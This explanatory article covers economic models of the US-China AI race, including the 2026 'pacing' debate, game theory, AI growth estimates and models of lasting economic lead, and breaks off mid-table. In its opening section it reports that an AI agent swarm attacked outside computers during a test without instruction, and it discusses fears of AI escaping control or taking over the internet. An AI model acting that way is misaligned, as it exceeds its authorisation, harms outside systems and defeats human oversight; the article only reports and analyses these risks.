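# Economic models of AI and the US-China competition: growth, technological lead and the cost of safety

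## The argument over AI safety and the race with China

The economics of US-China competition in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how much each country stands to gain from the technology, how long either can stay ahead, and what it costs to develop AI more carefully. American officials often present safety and speed as conflicting goals. American companies build the most capable AI systems and Chinese companies follow some months behind, so time spent on precautions appears to shorten the American lead. Much of the quantitative work on the subject consists of small models whose results follow from assumed inputs.

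The dispute intensified in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called for slower progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI systems, and this self-improvement loop could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. Second, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from the rival company OpenAI had attacked outside computers during a test without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

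He proposed "pacing", which meant developing frontier AI more slowly than companies could, but without stopping. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

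Amodei wrote that democracies can slow AI development only as far as the American lead over China allows, and that beyond that point Chinese projects "will pull ahead". *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) quotes this passage and then questions it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he believed could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Like his critics, Amodei wants to stay ahead of China, but unlike them he would use the lead to slow down.

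Two of Dario Amodei's competitors backed him at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also agreed. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" but did not want the United States to lose its edge. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, told the companies they could slow down by themselves if they were worried. A day later, Trump called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an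 AI slowdown*.

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named China getting ahead as America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he went further, saying that if the Chinese pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (Bloomberg, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Amodei's essay later cited him with approval on this point. Bessent's response to the call for pacing, on 3 October, was milder than Trump's. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*美财长贝森特批评 Anthropic、OpenAI 等风险警告*), he complained of alarmism without solutions, but said that laboratories that wanted to slow down should do so and that the government aimed to accelerate safely.

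By early December both sides had moved a little, but neither had given up its main claim. The administration had obtained a voluntary safety accord from the large AI companies and had opened talks with Beijing. L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reported that on 20 November Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails". He gave no specifics and repeated that America was first and China second. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the September proposal into principles for legislation, including a speed limit on the self-improvement loop. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers the China objection by arguing that America has other ways to restrain China and enough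 of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this, though he considers Anthropic's own safety practice badly inadequate.

### Five premises

Spelled out in economic terms, the argument against slowing down runs as follows.

1. AI will bring very large economic gains.
2. The country that is ahead secures those gains lastingly.
3. The American lead is small enough to lose.
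4. Safety costs enough speed to lose it.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks that safety removes.

Hardly anyone in the exchange disputes the first premise, that AI will raise economic growth. Amodei himself expects it to raise growth rates greatly. There is less agreement about how large the increase will be, and its size determines how much there is to gain from winning the race.

The second premise, put as a slogan, is "whoever wins AI wins", which assumes that the race has a finishing line. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that it has one. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Or America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. Even Anthropic, which wants policymakers to secure a "commanding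 lead" for democracies by 2028, counts adoption and worldwide distribution as parts of that lead, along with model intelligence.

Assessing the third premise requires a measure of the lead. A lead in months is the time since the leader had what the follower has now. If the best Chinese model in October matches the best American model of the previous April, the lead is six months. Observers estimated roughly that lead in late 2026. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* puts Chinese model-makers around six months behind "for some time". Whether six months is a large lead depends on what it is for. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to permit pacing, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that their implicit answer was that larger is always better. If so, the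 third premise no longer depends on the size of the gap, because no measurement of it could show that America has room to slow down.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese laboratories advance partly by following American ones. By ChinaTalk's figures, they are now 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. If this is right, each month of American delay would shorten the lead by less than a month, and testing the fourth premise by subtracting the delay from the lead would overstate the loss. A four-month delay, for example, would leave more than two months of a six-month lead.

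Bessent states the fifth premise in its strongest form. In Amodei's version, a Chinese project in the lead would run the same risks of losing control that careful American companies try to prevent, and if it kept control, China could dominate the democracies militarily. The first claim matters a good deal for the economics because it means that a slowdown that gives China the lead may only change who runs the risk. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming, in the same essay, that AI in Chinese hands will continue to obey the state.

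The premises can be tested separately because each calls for different evidence. Growth theory and measured productivity bear on the first, the history of earlier technologies on the second, comparisons of models on the third, and company budgets and schedules on the fourth. A person may accept four and reject the fifth. But the argument depends on all five, which makes it weaker than it sounds. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If one premise fails, this argument against slowing down fails, but slowing down may still be unwise. A military version of the argument holds that AI determines who wins wars, whatever its effect on incomes. That version can drop the first premise and replace lasting wealth in the second with lasting military power, but it still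 depends on the other three.

A defender of the race can reply that policy does not wait for certainty, and that a small chance of losing everything is reason enough to hurry. The reply is fair, and a line of algebra shows how far it goes. Suppose that a safety measure lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *p*, and that a catastrophe would cost *C*. Suppose that it also raises the chance of losing the lead by *q*, and that this loss would cost *L*. Leaving aside the direct expense, the measure is worth taking when

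*p* × *C* > *q* × *L*.

The first two premises are about the size of *L*, the third and fourth are about *q*, and the fifth compares the two sides. A measure that cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and adds five points to the chance of losing the lead is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as losing. Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" implies that *L* is enormous, but *C* is enormous too for an AI catastrophe of the kind Amodei describes. If the two are equally bad, the measure is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of losing the lead (*p* > *q*), and strong language about defeat does not help determine whether it does.

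### What "safety" covers

In much of the September exchange, people talked past each other because they used "safety" to mean several activities with very different costs. Safety investment is the money, staff, time or compute spent on making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, study and run AI systems. The safety tax is the capability or speed that a developer gives up by making the investment.

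Safety *research* is the search for ways to understand what happens inside a model and to train it to do what people intend. Development can continue in the meantime. The tax is the researchers and compute that would otherwise go into making models more capable.

*Testing before release* means that a company holds back a finished model while its own staff or outsiders check it. ChinaTalk argues that this is not pacing, because capabilities can keep growing inside the company. The delay loses the company months of sales but may barely reduce the country's lead. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, the lead could even grow, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from.

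*Slower development* is pacing in the strict sense, and the only safety measure discussed here that is designed to delay the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a country or in the world. A government could limit how much compute companies may use or how far AI may automate AI research.

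Speaker Johnson wants guardrails without losing the US's edge, which makes good sense if guardrails mean research and testing but is hard to defend if they also include slower development. Much the same is true of Bessent's wish to accelerate safely. When a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or be regulated, his reply about China covered both.

An older argument is that a technological lead gives the leader time to work on safety. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that advanced AI would give a decisive military advantage. It adds that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because in a tight race both sides would throw caution aside. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to widen the lead and a reason to give up some of it to take precautions, since the lead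 doesn't improve safety otherwise.

### What an economic model does

An economic model is a simplified, artificial setting used to work out which results follow from which assumptions. An economist chooses the assumptions, describes how one quantity changes another, puts in numbers and calculates the result.

The danger of developing some powerful kind of AI can be modeled, for example, as a 12-month period with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each month, given that none has happened yet. Economists call such a rate a hazard. The chance of getting through all 12 months is 0.99 to the 12th power, or 88.6 percent, so the probability of catastrophe is 11.4 percent.

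If slower development extends the dangerous period to 18 months but extra care halves the monthly hazard to 0.5 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8.6 percent. Without extra care, the hazard stays at 1 percent and the probability rises to 16.5 percent, because the world spends longer in danger. Whether the slowdown helps therefore depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei makes the same point when he says that pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers to come.

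These figures come from an *illustrative calibration*, in which the author picks plausible inputs to see how the model behaves, so they do not measure the real risk. An *estimate* starts from observations and has a margin of error that more observations can narrow. Researchers can estimate the size of the American lead by comparing the dates at which American and Chinese models reached the same test scores, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the monthly hazard of one. Many models of the race mix the two kinds of input, and a result that depends heavily on an uncertain input is at least as uncertain as that input.

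Illustrative models are still useful when their conclusions hold across different numbers. In the example, extending the dangerous period from 12 months to 18 reduces the total risk only if the monthly hazard falls by about a third or more. This is true whether the hazard starts at 1 percent a month or 0.1 percent. So it is possible to estimate how much a slowdown would have to reduce the hazard, as a proportion, without knowing how dangerous AI is.

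### The prisoner's dilemma

One country's best choice may depend on what the other does, so economists use game theory to study it. A game consists of the players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers showing how good each outcome is for each player. In the table, each country chooses between holding back for the sake of safety and racing. The first number in each cell is the American payoff, and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

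| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, America gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. America does better by racing either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. In this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome in which both race is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because each side could gain by racing while the other held back.

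The game changes if racing alone is dangerous enough, even for the winner, to be worth 2.5 instead of 4. America still does better to race if China races, but if China holds back, America now does better to hold back too, getting 3 instead of 2.5. Mutual restraint becomes a second Nash equilibrium alongside mutual racing, and each side's problem is being sure that the other will hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

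"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. His reasoning is correct in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't show which game the two countries are playing. That depends on what America would do if China did pause. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned over the risks, told the Associated Press that mutual slowing should be easy to arrange, which fits the stag hunt. Kumari reports that Amodei expects the incentive to break a broad agreement on speed could be enormous, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Coxon and Amodei disagree about how much a country would gain by racing alone.

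## How much growth AI could bring

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to growth range from less than a tenth of a percent a year to more than 30 percent a year. For comparison, output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Most of the disagreement is about how much human work AI can take over, and how soon.

### Adding up the tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. The gain in total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of combined labour and capital, is then

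productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Making a task cheaper raises output in proportion to the task's share of GDP. If a task makes up 1 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy saves 0.1 percent of its costs and can produce that much more.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Acemoglu took both inputs from existing studies. He assumed that AI would affect about 4.6 percent of tasks over ten years and cut their cost by an average of 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

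The share of tasks is easier to dispute than the saving. If the share rises to half and the saving stays the same, the gain is 7.2 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 percent a year. If the saving also rises to half, the gain is 25 percent, or about 2.3 percent a year, which would roughly double the normal growth of a rich economy. This second estimate is rough because the formula is accurate only for small changes. Large gains therefore require AI that takes on much more work than Acemoglu assumed and does it much more cheaply, but they don't require an unusual theory of growth.

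The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu sets aside the most important ways AI could affect the economy. It argues that AI could double the rate of productivity growth just by letting more scientific fields use computing power to make progress. Faster discovery raises output again every year, whereas a cost saving raises it only once.

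### AI workers that pay for more AI workers

Growth could be much faster if AI can do whatever a human worker does. Suppose an AI worker, together with the machines it uses, costs $100,000 to build and produces $150,000 worth of goods a year. If the economy reinvests 20 percent of its output in building more AI workers, each one adds $30,000 a year to that investment, enough to build 0.3 of another. Ignoring wear and tear, the number of AI workers and total output then both grow by 30 percent a year.

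Ordinary investment adds machines but not workers, so each worker has more machines and each new machine adds less output than the last. If investment can also produce AI that does the workers' jobs, the returns stop falling.

So far the growth is fast but steady. It speeds up if some of the AI workers do research, because better technology raises the output of all the others. The extra output pays for more AI workers, who find more ideas. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argues that population growth once sustained the same loop. More ideas meant more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The loop broke in the late 19th century, when richer families began to have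 fewer children, but AI that replaces labour would restore it.

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in less than three years. He concludes that this is plausible by 2100 but far from certain. He thinks stagnation is plausible too, because new ideas are getting harder to find and slower population growth means fewer new researchers. He cites a survey of growth experts, who all thought it 90 percent likely that average growth per person to 2100 would stay below 5 percent a year, although the survey gave them no information about advanced AI.

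Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same threshold. Their first calculation finds that growth accelerates if the return to research plus the return to adding machines and AI workers together exceeds 1. A study by Bloom and colleagues finds that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises the level of US technology by about 0.32 percent, so the second return must exceed 0.68. Doubling both machines and AI workers would then have to raise output by at least 60 percent. This condition looks easy to meet, since a second identical factory with identical workers ought to double output.

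Their second calculation leaves out technical progress altogether, as the $100,000 example does. With figures for the American economy, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. From the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, they put the cost at about $15,000. At that price a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, which is in line with the historical record of Western countries.

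This result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain performs. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to reinvest everything it produced to grow by 30 percent. Cheaper hardware would reduce the share it had to reinvest.

Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They take regulation seriously as an obstacle, but doubt that governments could sustain the worldwide coordination needed to prevent it for long. They also consider shortages of land and energy, people's preference for human-made goods, slow automation, and failure to make AI systems do what people want. They think none of these rules out explosive growth, often because critics have not said how much growth each obstacle would still allow.

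*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that this result follows trivially from the assumptions. If the returns to machines and AI workers fall even slightly short of what explosive growth requires, growth fades instead, and research productivity in the United States already halves every 13 years. But the figure of 0.32 takes that decline into account, so the objection works only if 0.32 itself falls as AI researchers multiply, as the essay predicts. Past data can't settle whether it will, because no economy has ever had an almost unlimited supply of researchers. The essay also objects that somebody has to buy all the output, and even the rich have only 24 hours a day to consume it.

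### The tasks that remain

AI may learn to do most tasks without learning to do all of them. Suppose making a product requires ten tasks that each take a worker an hour. If AI does five of them instantly and for free, the worker can make twice as many products in the same time. If AI does nine, the worker can make ten times as many. But output per worker can't rise further as long as the tenth task takes an hour of human time.

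In this example, automating half the work over 20 years adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, and automating 90 percent adds about 12. Automating 99 percent multiplies output by a hundred and adds about 26 points a year, still below the threshold for explosive growth. The example assumes that AI is free and that workers move easily to the remaining tasks, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

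Economists call the remaining tasks bottlenecks or weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the large gains. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) points out that Jones reaches this view while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing very quickly.

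Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) fits a model of this kind to American data. Machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, so automation mainly helps by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. A Markus' Academy summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

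Growth projections from the weak-link model vary widely with the speed of future automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a projection of 4 percent more output by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in the model's fastest scenario, but itself forecasts at least 30 percent, on the view that automation will come sooner. The model therefore implies slow growth only if the last weak links are assumed to persist for a long time, and there is little evidence on how long they will.

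One of those links may be checking AI's work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having AI do work is falling towards the cost of computing, while the cost of checking that work depends on scarce human time. Companies then have a reason to use unchecked work, and measured output can rise faster than its real value. If this is right, better ways of checking AI systems would raise growth as well as safety, so some safety investment would recover part of its cost.

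### When AI speeds up AI research

The self-improvement loop that worries Amodei is a smaller version of the same feedback, inside a single industry. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when this loop can sustain itself. With a fixed number of human researchers and chips, progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same level of AI capability with less compute, speeds up further improvements by more than 1 percent. If the speedup is less than 1 percent, progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips, though AI can still help researchers a great deal.

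To apply the condition, they multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1.

- **The return to research** is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which gives 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability** is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, for every 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.
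- **The effect of capability on research** is how much one more point on the index adds to research productivity. Nobody has measured it properly.

The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive (1 divided by 6.5). One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16 points gained since February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9 percent a point, less than the 15 percent the feedback needed, which would have raised productivity about ninefold. The economists think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to be growing.

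Their conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, and 9 percent would be enough. But technical workers surveyed by the AI-testing organisation METR said AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be 2 to 4 percent a point. "Not yet" seems the better reading, though I would not call it a measurement.

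A self-sustaining loop might also add little to GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI might improve very quickly at software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at messier work.

### Productivity gains so far

Software is the best place to look for large gains because AI is further along there than anywhere else. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, to agents that work alone. The table shows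 the combined effect of adopting all of these tools.

| Stage of production | Output relative to developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the extra code did not become extra software, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the human work still needed to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and later human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified process with two equally important stages and that elasticity, even an unlimited supply of code would raise final output by only 26 percent.

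The economists then looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. The apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover the software that companies write for themselves, so it may miss some of the gain. Developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, although the adopters' output had not been diverging from the comparison group's beforehand.

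Other evidence on single tasks is mixed. Demirer and colleagues report that most studies find gains of 15 to 50 percent, but a randomised trial in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent less productive.

In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 percent a year. This is about seven times Acemoglu's estimate but far below explosive growth. GDP leaves out some of the benefit, because people value AI chatbots at considerably more than they pay for them.

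Most of these figures are for the United States, and China's gains could be larger or smaller. Acemoglu's formula would give China a smaller gain because its economy has more farm and factory work, and so fewer tasks that software can do alone. In the AI-worker model, China's high saving rate is an advantage. A country that saved 40 percent of its output but otherwise resembled the United States would pass 30 percent growth with AI workers costing up to about $40,000, compared with $15,000 at a saving rate of 20 percent. China would still need the chips, and its lower output per worker would reduce this advantage.

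### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose a slowdown delays all of AI's economic gains by a year. If AI raises output once, by a fixed percentage, the delayed economy catches up once its gains are complete, and the total loss is that same percentage of one year's GDP. If AI raises the growth rate for good, the delayed economy doesn't catch up while the fast growth lasts. For example, a one-year delay to a jump in annual growth from 2 to 30 percent leaves output 22 percent lower in every following year than it would have been without the delay (1 − 1.02/1.30).

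| Growth view | Gain from AI | Cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% over ten years | 0.66% of one year's GDP in total |
| Jones and Tonetti, as Coey reports | 4% by 2040 | 4% of one year's GDP in total |
| Acemoglu's formula with half of all tasks | 7.2% over ten years | 7.2% of one year's GDP in total |
| Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario | growth of 13% a year | about 10% of GDP in each year of fast growth |
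| Explosive growth | growth of 30% a year | about 22% of GDP in each year of fast growth |

These calculations count productivity gains as output gains and weight future and present income equally. They probably overstate the cost of pacing, because companies could keep learning to use existing models while the frontier advanced more slowly. If the limit on output is human review, as it seems to be in software, delaying a frontier model costs even less. The table also leaves out any loss from falling behind China, which depends on whether a lead lasts.

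Delaying AI has a high economic cost only once AI can do nearly all work, but the dangers may come sooner. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. An AI system that was superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab while people were still doing most of the economy's other tasks. A year's delay during that period would reduce output only slightly.

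## Whether an early lead becomes lasting economic dominance

Britain lost its monopoly on machinery, and the United States its dominance in semiconductors, because rivals learned to copy the technology, according to the post accompanying the report *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Income gaps between countries can last much longer than such technological leads. Anthropic (2025) notes that living standards diverged widely between countries as electricity, the combustion engine and indoor plumbing spread.

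The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is true only if the leader gains a decisive economic advantage, meaning a self-reinforcing lead that the follower eventually can no longer close by its own efforts. It is not enough for the follower to catch up slowly.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Davidson, 2025) gives the simplest argument that AI could turn an early lead into lasting economic dominance. If all economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI workers accelerate growth, a larger economy can pull away from a smaller one. In Davidson's illustration, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate.

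The same thing happens if the leader stays ahead by a fixed time, for example if the follower always produces what the leader produced a year earlier.

| Output doubles every | Leader's output relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 1.09 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |

The ratio of the leader's output to its rival's is 2 to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. In Davidson's example, one economy starts out 50 percent larger than its rival, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, its lead is seven doublings and it is 128 times as large.

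A lead of about six months, the usual estimate for the United States, would give the leader only 14 percent more output if growth were 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth. For the same lead to give a hundredfold advantage, output would have to double about every four weeks. Davidson finds doubling times of weeks plausible at the limits of technology, but he expects machines and factories to double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work. At that rate, a six-month lead would give the leader 41 percent more output.

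Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others, because countries that trade with each other grow together. Whether a country can pull ahead therefore depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it, since they produce the other 75 percent. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader needs a bloc that produces more than half of world output.

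Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 70 percent. The same rise would give China two-thirds. But Britain took 400 years, so the comparison is little guide to how fast a modern country could do it. By Davidson's figures, an American-led bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would already produce just over half of world output.

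No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on essential steps in many countries, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Davidson replies that each country's share of world output would stay about the same, and that a fast-growing leader would soon recover. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

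### How quickly followers can copy

Davidson finds it a more convincing objection that know-how diffuses from the leader to followers, who can copy technology the leader had to discover. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the 20th century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was enough on its own to make similar models easier to build. A country can also buy a new robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

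Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build better robots with German machines. Both sides profit, but the robots and much of the know-how end up in Germany. He expects most new manufacturing to be outside the United States because most of the world's factories and workers are there. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that American companies want to make. Such a ban would make America poorer at first and could send foreign customers to Chinese AI companies.

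He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. In the version he thinks most likely, the United States and its allies extend their export controls to shut out authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in Washington might also try to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any such effort would succeed and calls his conclusions speculative.

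Diffusion weakens the argument most if copying speeds up along with growth. If a follower needs a year to take a product apart and equip a factory, however fast the leader is growing, the lead stays at one year. The leader's output then rises from 2 to 16 times the follower's as the doubling time falls from a year to three months. If the follower's AI engineers also copy four times as fast, the lead shrinks to three months and the ratio stays at 2. A follower with no comparable AI fits the first case, while one six months behind has capable AI of its own and probably falls somewhere between the two.

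A bloc that shut out the rest might itself split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

His second argument is that a country could seize unowned resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 60 percent of world output captured 60 percent of these resources, its relative position would not change, and he does not know whether it could capture more. But seizing them could still make a temporary lead permanent, because followers would otherwise catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. This argument depends on enormous industry in space, so it has little bearing on a lead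 of months in 2026.

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it has sole access to the best AI for 9 months and starts with $1 trillion of machines and factories. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else, it would have to double its capital every month. If doubling took a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion in that time. Davidson thinks the company is unlikely to succeed, though he later raised his estimate of its chances because its AI could by then be well beyond human level.

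### The gaps in Sytsma's model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, builds a model in which a lead can either fade or feed on itself. It has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any job a person can do. It follows the gaps between the two economies rather than their absolute size. The output gap is

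output gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap).

Capital means buildings, machines and other productive assets, and its usual share of national income is 0.3. Technology is how much each unit of labour produces, whether that labour comes from a person or an AI system. Deployment is how much AI labour the economy uses alongside human labour.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of zero means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

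Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's, AI gives it 1.5 times as much labour per person, and both have the same capital per person. The leader's output per person is then 3^0.7, or about 2.2, times the follower's. Higher productivity attracts investment, and once capital has adjusted, the leader produces three times as much per person. Sytsma runs the model both with capital that adjusts at once and with capital that adjusts over years.

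Let *T* be the technology gap, *D* the deployment gap, *Y* the output gap, and *H* the gap in hardware, meaning the compute for running AI. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in *T* = *a* × *T* + *b* × *D*
- change in *D* = *c* × *T* − *d* × *D* − *k* × (*D* − *H*)
- change in *H* = *m* × *Y* − *h* × *H*

The term with *k* applies only when *D* is larger than *H*, that is, when the leader lacks the hardware to use AI as widely as it wants. *H* then also replaces *D* in the first equation and in the output gap, because a country learns only from AI that it runs.

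| Input | What it measures | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Whether a technology gap grows or shrinks by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; a calculation about automated AI research |
| *b* | How much using AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 | Speculation |
| *c* | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 | Speculation |
| *d* | How fast a deployment gap closes | 0.09 to 0.36 | The spread of smartphones |
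| *h* | How fast a hardware gap closes | 0.10 to 0.37 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
| *k* | How tightly hardware limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 | Speculation |
| *m* | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP |

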